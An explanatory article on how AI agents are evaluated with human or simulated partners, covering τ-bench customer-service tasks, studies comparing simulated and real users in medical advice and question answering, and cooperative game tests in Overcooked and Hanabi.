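# Evaluating AI agents with human collaborators

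## What is tested when an agent has a partner

An AI agent is a software system that works through a task in several steps, such as calling tools, editing files or making moves in a game, and chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Developers usually measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with an automatic score. In many benchmarks the agent receives everything it needs at the start and then works alone. But much of the work that companies want agents to do involves a person, such as a customer who wants to return something or a programmer who changes her mind about a feature. Evaluation with human collaborators measures how an agent performs when such a person takes part.

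An interactive test has an agent, a partner and a task environment. The partner can be a person, but in most published tests it is a program. The environment is whatever the two can observe or change, such as a shop's order records, a shared document or a game board. The agent and partner take turns acting, or act at the same time in a fast game. Each action changes the environment or adds to the conversation, and so affects what they do next. One complete attempt at a task is called a session. When a session ends, a scoring rule converts the result into a number called the team outcome.

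### A customer-service session from start to finish

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used test of this form, built at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. It covers an airline and an online shop. The shop has 500 invented customers, 50 kinds of product, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks.

In one of those tasks the customer, Yusuf Rossi, has just received an order of five items. He wants to swap the keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and the smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with coloured lighting, he will take one with no backlight. A language model plays Rossi. It receives these wishes in writing, along with his zip code and a note that he is detail-oriented and wants everything dealt with in one go. It has access to the conversation but not to the agent's other actions.

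The agent never sees that instruction. It has a document of shop rules and 15 tools, which are its only access to the database. Seven of the tools change records (for example, to cancel an order or exchange an item), and the rest mostly look things up. The rules require the agent to check who the customer is, and to give the details of any change and get a yes before making it. Each order allows only one exchange request, so the agent has to collect every item before submitting. Neither side can finish the task alone, because the agent doesn't know what the customer wants and the customer doesn't have the rules or stock lists.

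The session stops when the simulated user sends a stop signal or the agent has taken 30 actions. The software then compares the final database with the one correct version, in which a single request exchanges both items. The wording of the conversation and the number of look-ups don't affect this check. For the comparison to be fair, the instruction must leave only one right answer, which is why it includes the detail about the backlight. The keyboard Rossi would like best is out of stock, and the shop has two other full-size clicky models, one with a white backlight and one with none, so either could count as correct without the fallback.

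In some tasks, the software also checks what the agent told the customer. Another customer, Mei Davis, wants to know how much money each of two options would save her, so the software searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". A session scores 1 if it passes every check that applies and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 1 does not guarantee that the agent followed the rules. An agent would still pass if it made the right exchange without waiting for the customer to say yes, as the rules require.

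They also published a full record of the Rossi task with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent. The simulated user opened by mentioning "a couple of exchanges" but then described only the keyboard. The agent found the replacement, got the user's confirmation and submitted the request, which changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". The simulated user brought up the thermostat only after that. The agent found the right model and the user confirmed again, but the second request returned an error because the order no longer counted as delivered. The agent passed the case to human staff. The database held one exchange instead of two, and the session scored 0.

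Yao and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent, which overlooked the one-request rule. That seems right, especially since the shop rules require the agent to remind the customer to list every item. But the failure also depended on what the simulated user said. If the user had named both items in its first request, the same agent might well have put them into one exchange and scored 1, while still overlooking the rule.

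Because the language models vary their wording from one attempt to the next, the same task can come out differently each time. Yao and colleagues therefore report pass^k, the chance that k separate attempts at a task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n:

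pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over tasks.

With four successes in eight attempts, pass^1 is 0.5 and pass^2 is 6/28, or about 0.21. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026 with corrections to the original tasks, reports a higher score, about 85%, for text agents that reason before replying.

### Who can play the partner

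The simplest partner is a fixed script, a program that follows prewritten lines or rules. A script for the Rossi task might ask for the keyboard, say yes, ask for the thermostat and say yes again. It costs almost nothing to run and behaves identically in every session, so any change in the score comes from the agent's side. But it fails when the agent asks something the script's writer did not foresee. Dialogue researchers relied on such rule-based partners for years before language models could take the role.

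In games, the most readily available partner for an agent is a copy of itself. Training or testing an agent with a copy is called self-play, and it produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, where the other player is an opponent. On a cooperative task, a copy is unusually easy to work with because it shares all of the agent's habits.

A human proxy is a program trained to imitate recorded human play. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, made proxies for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and rely on hints. They trained a network on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from a website for enthusiasts to predict each move from what the player had seen. Imitation alone works poorly in situations missing from the recordings, so they trained the network further by having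 it play for points, with a penalty for drifting from the imitated style. The finished proxies no longer learn, but they respond to what their partner has done earlier in the game. Researchers can test an agent in 1,000 games with the proxies through a server, which keeps anyone from training on them.

Few proxies are built from that much data. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) uses *Overcooked*, a video game about a shared kitchen that is a common test of teamwork between people and AI. The paper splits an existing set of human recordings 70/30, trains one proxy on each part, and uses the proxy from the smaller part only for evaluation. This is sound practice, because an agent could otherwise score well by having learned the quirks of the proxy that tests it. But the smaller part holds only three to five recorded games for each kitchen layout,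 so the evaluation proxy represents very few people on very few occasions.

A simulated user is a language model that a developer has prompted or fine-tuned to play the user, as in the Rossi task. Unlike a script, it can answer a question nobody anticipated, and it needs no recordings of people doing the task. New benchmarks still rely on simulated users. *T1-Bench* (2026), which covers several service industries, pairs the agent with a simulated customer and involves no human participants.

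The last option is a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to take the simulated user's place in all 165 τ-bench tasks, and kept the agent and the scoring as they were. Swapping one component and holding the rest fixed makes it possible to trace a difference in results to the partner. (It does not make the participants real customers. They were playing a role from a written instruction, and nobody had a keyboard to send back.)

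### The score belongs to the pair

Game researchers have a compact way to write down what such a test measures. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use J(π₁, π₂) for the average score that two players earn together when one follows strategy π₁ and the other π₂. The same notation fits any interactive test: J(agent, partner) is the average team outcome over many sessions of that agent with that partner. The number a benchmark prints next to an agent's name is an average of these values over one chosen set of partners,

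score(agent) = Σ w(p) · J(agent, p),

where w(p) is the share of sessions with partner p. Someone chose the set and the shares, and a different choice can give a different score for the same agent. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's shop tasks and changed only the language model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

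Removing the partner altogether makes a bigger difference. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) wrote telephone-support tasks in which some of the controls, such as the airplane-mode switch, are on the customer's phone, and the agent has to talk a simulated user through them. They also tested a solo version, in which the agent had a summary of the problem and every control. GPT-4.1 scored 18 percentage points lower on the shared version than on the solo one, and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, scored 25 points lower.

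A toy example shows how much these numbers can differ. Two players meet in a narrow corridor, and each must step to their own left or their own right. If they choose the same side, they pass and score 1; otherwise they collide and score 0. A developer trains an agent by self-play twice. One run produces an agent that steps left, and the other produces an agent that steps right. Cross-play means testing an agent with partners it did not train with, usually from other training runs. Suppose people in this corridor step left 70% of the time.

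| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play with the other run | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned "left" | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Learned "right" | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |

Each agent has learned a convention, a rule that works only if its partner follows it too. Neither side of the corridor is better in itself. Any convention gets full marks in self-play, and although cross-play shows that the conventions are arbitrary, neither test distinguishes the two agents. The developer needs information about how people behave to learn that "left" is more than twice as good with them. A high cross-play score would not provide that information. If a quirk in the training software led ten runs in a row to "right", those ten agents would score 1 with each other but only 0.3 with people.

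The 70% figure could mean that seven people in ten always go left, or that everyone goes left seven times in ten. The difference matters only when the agent crosses paths with the same person repeatedly. If people have fixed habits, an agent that copies the person's previous step would pass every time after the first crossing. If they choose afresh each time, it would match them only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, compared with 70% if it always went left. Real people may also adjust to the agent while it adjusts to them, which no fixed percentage captures.

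Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents by one self-play method, varying only the network design and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 when playing with each other. In one mismatched pair, one agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second".

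Agents can avoid some arbitrary conventions without any data about people. Hu and colleagues describe a game with ten levers, in which two strangers score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained through self-play settle on one of the nine, but two strangers who each pick one of those nine at random can expect only 0.11 points. Agents trained to allow for a partner who might see the nine differently choose the tenth, because it is the only lever that stands out, and collect 0.9 with each other. The corridor has no option that stands out in this way.

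Hu and colleagues came to think that high cross-play was necessary for playing well with people, and a short trial with members of a board-game club was consistent with that view. Their claim is about training methods, so the single "left" agent, which scores 0 in cross-play and 0.7 with people, doesn't refute it. The developer who got "left" was lucky, because a method that settles on "left" or "right" by chance will produce agents that average 0.5 with people.

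### Collaborators and graders

People also appear in AI evaluation as graders, who read a finished answer or transcript and rate it. Zhou and colleagues separate the two jobs that a real or simulated user can have in a benchmark: producing the user's side of the conversation and judging how the agent did. Evaluation with human collaborators is about people in the first job.

A grader who read the Rossi transcript could mark it as a failure and point to the rule the agent overlooked, but could not change when the thermostat came up. A participant in Rossi's place might have changed the conversation by mentioning both items at once, asking whether to send them back together, or giving up when the agent asked for an email address. What the participant does depends on how the agent behaves, and the team outcome depends on both. One person can both participate and grade, as when Zhou and colleagues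 had each participant fill in a survey about the agent straight after the session. The two roles still need separate checks, particularly when a language model takes them over, because a model can converse like a person but judge differently.

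## Deciding whether a claim needs evidence from people

Replacing a simulated user with real people costs money and time, so a developer has to decide which claims call for it. The general argument for testing with people has three premises:

1. Agents in everyday use often work with people.
2. People leave out information, misread replies, change their goals and reject output.
3. These behaviours change how tasks turn out.

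It concludes that results from tests without people do not settle claims about use with people.

The first premise is well supported for chatbots but less so for agents. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao et al., 2026) studied 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai website from April and May 2026. The person led and the AI assisted in 72% of them, while the AI did the work with little or no human input in 18.2%. But the sample excludes the company's agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, where the share of work done with little or no human input could well be higher.

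The same data support most of the second premise. Users tended to open with loose, high-level requests. Friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, appeared in 49.7% of conversations. In 42.0% of those cases, a vague request and the model's misreading of it made each other worse, and in another 19.4% the friction began with the user alone. Users rarely rejected an output outright (1–2%), because they usually reworked the ones they disliked. None of the measures tracks changes of goal. A language model assigned all these labels, and the researchers tuned each kind of label on ten conversations from another collection, so the percentages are rough.

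The third premise varies most from task to task. In the Rossi session, the order of the user's two requests was enough to turn a possible score of 1 into a 0. When someone asks an agent to convert a document from one format to another, the person's habits affect the result much less, and a solo result may predict real use quite well.

The conclusion also leaves open whether a solo score is too high or too low. A ranking from solo tests would still hold if working with people lowered every agent's score by the same amount. And a simulated user could supply the missing evidence if it left out the same facts and misread the same replies as people do, though someone would have to check that it did.

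### Medical advice with and without people

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested the third premise with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group used whatever they would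 normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

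The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, so about 26 points of the 60-point fall arose because the right suggestion never came up. The rest arose because it came up but did not reach the participant's answer. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those 16 the user never added further symptoms. In two other conversations, participants sent GPT-4o very similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only one had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which a doctor would have asked about.

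The later loss has a different cause. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants chose among the models' suggestions only slightly better than chance.

Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o, which was instructed to have no medical knowledge and to use everyday language. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, well above the human figures. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 scenario-model pairings, they chose the right action in all ten runs or in none. Their scores did not show which scenarios people would find hard. Where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on choosing the right action, people scored only 2 to 3 points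 higher, and for naming conditions, higher simulated scores were not associated with higher human scores. Exam scores were also a poor guide to people's results. On some topics the models scored over 80% on medical licensing exam questions, while people using them scored under 20% on the matching scenario.

Part of the gap on conditions may come from the scoring. An answer that names more conditions has more chances to match the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 on average. The question about the course of action allows only one answer. The gap there was about 12 points, and for Llama 3 it was too small to rule out chance. The participants were also not ill, and they might have described symptoms of their own more fully. The simulated patients came from one short prompt to one model, so their failure is weak evidence about better-built ones.

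The models are also old. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and a model from late 2026 might ask about sudden onset without prompting. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but leave open whether users would benefit. The finding that exams and simulated patients did not predict how people would do is less dated than the scores. A developer in 2024 whose model had excellent exam results and good results with simulated patients would have had no warning that people did no better with the product than without it.

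### When the person raises the score

Adding a person can also improve performance. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants worked first alone, then in conversation with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. Alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. People working with GPT-4o were more accurate than GPT-4o alone. After adjusting for question difficulty and participant ability, working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by 16.

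GPT-4o therefore did worse with people than alone in the medical study, but better with people in this one, so its solo score was neither an upper nor a lower limit on what it achieved with a partner. The gap between models also shrank, from 32 points alone to about 8 with people, with overlapping margins of error. The tasks may explain why the studies differed. A multiple-choice question is complete and lists the possible answers, whereas the medical scenarios mixed the important symptoms with other details and left participants to decide what to report. Neither study varied this directly.

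The average over many experiments lies between these two results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each difference with Hedges' g, which is essentially

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation of the scores.

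Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

The combination of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. One team in the collection used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI on photographs of birds. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

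Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers released an update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI and used AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. *AutoAnalysis* reports 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers and finds a similar pattern. People working with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Only 171 of the comparisons include a measurement of the AI alone. The other nine-tenths can show that the AI helped the person, but not that the person added anything to the AI. Results also varied so much between experiments that the averages poorly predict how any particular product will do. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

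The averages may also depend on how experimenters treat participants. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. With feedback, the human–AI combination scored 0.12 above the better of the two alone, and without it 0.17 below, though neither figure clearly differs from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its advice, with the combination 0.30 above with feedback and 0.31 below without it. No experiment varied the feedback itself, so something else about those papers could explain the difference. Even so, a developer who gives people one session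 and no feedback is mostly measuring how newcomers perform, and regular users may do better.

### Whether people should be part of the standard test

Some researchers want tests with people to become routine. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue for more "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task jointly. Their project page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, writes the result as

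Y = f(K, L),

where Y is performance, K is the computing budget in tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and L is minutes of human time. An ordinary benchmark measures only f(K, 0). A full evaluation would add the person alone, f(0, L), and the two together, f(K, L), and could then estimate what one more minute of the person's time is worth.

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks that set AI against people steer developers towards replacing workers, and that scoring teams of people and AI would steer them towards helping workers instead. This argument about incentives could be true even if solo scores predicted team scores perfectly, so the medical study is no evidence for it. It also has less support of its own because, as Kulveit and colleagues note, economic models seldom examine how leaderboards and benchmark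 design direct research. Even if the argument is right, not every test would need real people, because tests with good simulated teammates would reward the same qualities.

One objection to all this is that people are handing over more of the work. Even on the Claude.ai website, Shao and colleagues found that the AI worked largely on its own in 58.7% of conversations about making presentations. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UpBench*, gave agents 322 simple jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, where they work. Claude Sonnet 4 met every required criterion on 39.8% of the jobs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did so on about 20%. One round of feedback from an expert raised these rates by 11 to 14 percentage points. Whether that is worth paying for depends on the job. If a success is worth V, a method with success rate s and cost c returns sV − c on average, so the dearer method pays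 off only when V exceeds

V* = (c₂ − c₁) / (s₂ − s₁),

where 1 is the agent alone and 2 is the agent with feedback. Suppose feedback adds $10 to the average cost of a job and 0.125 to the success rate. V* is then $80, and anything worth less should go to the agent alone. Today's agents are stronger than those of 2025, and as failures become rarer, someone still has to check every job to find them, which pushes the threshold up.

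For jobs below the threshold, testing without a collaborator is appropriate, but the request still comes from a person. In UpBench, experts checked whether each job post gave enough context and wrote acceptance criteria, which the agent received with the job. A client who types two vague sentences provides no such criteria. A test without a collaborator supports a claim about unattended use only if its requests resemble the ones people write.

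The main practical objections to studies with people are cost and delay. A new model can replace the one under study before the results appear. Bean and colleagues' paper came out more than a year after data collection ended. But the collection took only eight weeks, and paying the 1,298 participants £2.25 each cost about £2,900, not counting platform fees or the doctors' and researchers' time. Much of the delay came from analysis and publication, which a company testing its own product can shorten.

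This reply is weaker when the claim concerns professionals or effects that take time to appear. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had help from a language model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the model, but the 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so even a trial this large did not confirm a benefit. Nobody can repeat such a trial for every model update. Kulveit and colleagues propose solo benchmarks for basic screening, simulated people for quick design work, and real participants for systems close to deployment. This division is sensible, but a late update could still change how people work with the agent in ways that benchmarks and simulations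 miss.

Developers also need to know what an agent can do by itself, particularly when the ability is dangerous. If an agent could break into a computer network unaided, that would matter whether or not it was a good collaborator. Kulveit and colleagues accept solo tests for this purpose. They add that tests for misuse, such as help with designing a biological weapon, are tests of a person and an AI together, and that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the danger. Riedl and Weidmann's data lend this some support, because people improved with a model even on questions the model could not solve alone. The medical study suggests that solo tests can also overestimate what people will achieve with a model, since users failed to get answers that the models had. A developer may still want to act on a dangerous solo result, because some users will be much more skilled than the average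 participant.

### The least evidence for each kind of claim

The effect of an approval step, in which a person must confirm an action before the agent takes it, depends entirely on what people do. More than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis gave a person the final decision, yet people and AI together were still less accurate than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people. Riedl and Weidmann also examined an older experiment that put people in a position similar to that of someone approving an agent's actions. The 1,621 participants answered questions either alone or with fixed advice from an AI, which they could not discuss with it. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it.

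A simulated customer's "yes" in τ-bench is evidence that the agent asked for confirmation, but not that a real customer would notice if the order contained the wrong keyboard. To test that, a tester has to show people a mix of correct actions and actions known to be wrong, and count how many of each they block. Sessions should last long enough for people's attention to slip.

When a claim is about productivity, the comparison group matters as much as the participants, so the Kenyan trial and the trials with software developers both include people working without the AI.

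| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| **Solo capability:** the agent can do this task unaided | Repeated solo runs on tasks with a reliable check of the result | How it performs with a person; an agent that fails alone may succeed with help |
| **Regression between versions:** the new version is no worse than the old one | Both versions on the same tasks with the same unchanged artificial partner, with enough runs to tell a real drop from chance | Changes that appear only in response to things the artificial partner never does |
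| **Ranking for users:** people do better with agent A than with agent B | People working with each agent on the same tasks, or simulated users whose rankings match people's on similar agents and tasks | Whether the order holds for other users, or after practice |
| **Safety of an approval step:** people will stop harmful actions | People like the intended approvers, reviewing a realistic stream of actions that includes known errors | Very rare errors, and attention over weeks or months |
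| **Productivity:** people get more done with the agent | A randomised comparison with people using their usual tools on realistic work, counting the time they spend checking and repairing output | Long-term effects on skill, and results with later models |

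## Testing coordination in games before and with people

Cooperative games are good for testing whether an artificial partner can stand in for a person. Both players get the same score, a session can take one minute, and the tester can swap the partner without changing anything else. Several research groups have run the same agents with artificial partners and then with people, so the two sets of results are directly comparable.

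### Two cooks in one kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, introduced Overcooked-AI, a simplified research version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps, or about a minute. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of them, but the cooks cannot send each other messages.

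The five standard kitchens call for different kinds of coordination. In Coordination Ring, the cooks have to circle in the same direction or they block each other. In Forced Coordination, the ingredients are on one side of a counter and the pots on the other, so neither cook can make a soup alone. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has a complete kitchen and can make soup without the other.

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people for each kitchen, divided the games into two halves, and trained a human proxy on each half. They used one proxy as a training partner and the other only as a test partner. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves, but with the test proxy they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. Agents trained with the first proxy did much better with the test proxy. The test proxy played clumsily, but this explains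 only part of the self-play agents' drop in score, because an agent trained with the test proxy scored far higher with it.

The pattern was weaker with real people. The agent trained with a proxy beat the self-play agents in most kitchens, but the difference was statistically significant in only some of them. The proxy predicted these players much less accurately than the recorded ones, yet training with it still helped. A planning program that relied on the same kind of proxy did worse. It worked well only when its model of the partner was exactly right, and otherwise it often got stuck.

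*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how much self-play agents can lose with unfamiliar partners. In Coordination Ring, its self-play agents averaged 287 points with copies of themselves but 41 with agents from other training runs, or about 14 soups compared with two. In Asymmetric Advantages, the same method scored 500 with copies and 499 with agents from other runs. Kitchens like this one do not test coordination with any partner, because the cooks can ignore each other.

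Self-play works in competitive games because an opponent's mistakes help the agent. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive one, the agent picks the move that guarantees it at least 3 points, the opponent replies badly, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative one, the agent picks the move that leads to 8 points if its partner does its part, but the partner does something else and both get 1. The same kind of failure can happen in the kitchen. Suppose a person stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the agent faces a half-filled pot. The efficient plan is for the person to turn back and fetch an onion while the agent serves the soup. A self-play agent has only trained with partners that would do so, so it goes for a dish. If the person also goes for a dish, nobody fills the pot.

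### Partners with different habits and skills

Recordings of people are expensive, so Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to replace them with a varied set of artificial partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents separately through self-play. Each has a different random starting point, so they can settle on different conventions. The method saves a copy of each agent at three points: before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end. This produces 96 partners, ranging from unskilled to expert. A new agent then trains with partners drawn at random from this set. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent must do all the adapting.

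Including unskilled partners in training more than doubled deliveries in tests with a human proxy, from 4.7 soups per game with only finished partners to 10.6 with the full method. Adding more training runs helped up to a point, raising deliveries from 8.4 with four runs to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128.

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online for a within-person study, in which each participant works with several of the agents being compared. Everyone played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, with the agents in random order. After every second game, participants reported which of their last two partners they preferred, and how strongly. They earned ten cents per soup on top of a fixed payment. The average bonus was $6.74, which implies about 67 soups per person, or 3.4 per game across all the agents.

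Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soup. They led teams with the agent trained with a human proxy by 7.8 standard errors, teams with agents that had trained together as a population by 8.2, and teams with self-play agents by 12.3. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of these, by 2.0, 2.5 and 4.9 standard errors respectively. The preference over the proxy-trained agent is only just significant (p = 0.047), partly because there were fewer preference ratings than scores.

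The recorded games help explain the Fictitious Co-Play agent's behaviour. In kitchens with two pots, it used both about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant noticed that some partners moved around them, while others got stuck until the participant stepped aside.

Fictitious Co-Play beat an agent trained with very little human data. That agent's training proxy had learned from half of five recorded games per kitchen, so the result does not show that human data is useless.

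### When score and liking come apart

Two of the agents in that study led to similar numbers of deliveries, so the score alone would not have shown a difference between them, but participants clearly preferred the agent trained with a human proxy to the one trained in a population (p = 0.003).

In the best-known example, *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) found that people playing the card game Hanabi preferred a rule-based partner to a learned one, although team scores did not clearly differ. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that learned agents in the wider field had moved slightly ahead of rule-based ones in score, but people still regarded the rule-based ones as better teammates. This is probably because programmers write rule-based agents to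 follow conventions that human players already use. Even the best rule-based agents, however, averaged 15 points with a human partner, compared with 17 for pairs of people on a Hanabi website.

People can stop using a product if they dislike its agent, however well the team scores, so a tester has to ask separately whether they like the agent. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires for this purpose, partly from a study in which 94 people each played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned one.

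### What artificial partners leave out

The partners in Fictitious Co-Play differ in skill and habits, but all of them learned only to deliver soup, and people may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) adds tomatoes to the kitchen and describes a person who wants to make tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent puts in onions anyway, which produces a mixed soup worth nothing.

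Human proxies have a different weakness. They learn from few recordings and blend together the people in them. Even if each person in the corridor has a fixed habit, a simple proxy trained on everyone's steps would go left at random 70% of the time, and an agent that learns its partner's habit would score no higher for it. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports similar variety in the kitchen, where 25 players followed several different conventions in Coordination Ring.

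Proxies can also fail at the task itself. Carroll and colleagues' proxies sometimes got stuck repeating one action, such as walking into the other cook, until a rule forced a random move. In two of the five kitchens, the proxies scored well below the average person. More recordings would help, but they can also be biased. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) notes that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, so a proxy trained on completed games would have too few examples of how people play when things go wrong.

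In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also criticise tests that use self-play agents as partners. Strouse and colleagues had tested their agent with self-play agents it had never met, but these were trained in much the same way as its training partners. Wang and colleagues compared two such sets and found that they behaved alike, so a method that trains on self-play partners has an advantage in the test. Cross-play between finished agents has a similar problem if some of them have trained with each other's partners, and removing the shared partners means the agents no longer face the same test.

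Their alternative is to build test partners with preferences of their own, in four steps:

1. Give each partner extra rewards or penalties for up to three kinds of event. One might lose 20 points whenever it picks up a dish and gain 10 for taking an onion. It still earns something for deliveries, so it has no reason to sabotage the game.
2. Train each partner together with a second agent that receives only the normal points. This second agent approximates the partner's *best response*, meaning the strategy that does as well as possible with that partner.
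3. Discard pairs that cannot deliver a single soup, then choose up to 30 partners whose best responses differ as much as possible.
4. Add half-trained versions of the chosen partners, so that the test also includes less skilled ones.

For the third step, the software counts how often each kind of event happens when a best response plays with its partner, and stores the counts as a list θ. It then fills a table K with the products of these lists and looks for the set of partners with the largest determinant:

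K_ij = θ_i · θ_j, diversity = det(K).

The determinant is zero if two best responses have identical counts. Two cooks with different quirks may need exactly the same help from a partner, and testing with both then adds little.

Wang and colleagues also change the score. In the notation used earlier, an agent's score with partner p is

J(agent, p) / J(best response to p, p).

Each score is the agent's points divided by the points the best response to the same partner would have earned. An agent that earns 60 points scores 0.75 with a slow partner if the best response would have earned 80, but only 0.5 with a partner capable of 120. The final figure is the average of the middle half of these scores, so a few extreme partners cannot dominate it.

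To check the test against people, they analysed games from 145 participants, each of whom played with seven agents in two kitchens. They ranked five of the training methods by their scores with people, and then by their scores with each kind of artificial partner. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Test partner | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
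|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval's partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

These figures overstate how well all three kinds of partner reproduce the ranking found with people, because plain self-play came last every time. Among the other four methods, the correlation in Counter Circuit falls to 0.2 for the human proxy and −0.8 for the self-play agents, which almost reverse the order found with people. ZSC-Eval's partners still match that order exactly there. But five methods in two kitchens is a small sample, and one of the five trains with partners that have hidden preferences, built in much the same way as ZSC-Eval's own. Wang and colleagues' objection to overlap between training and testing applies to that method too. Designers also have to choose the events in advance, and real people may have preferences that those events don't cover.

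### Whether the order of methods holds

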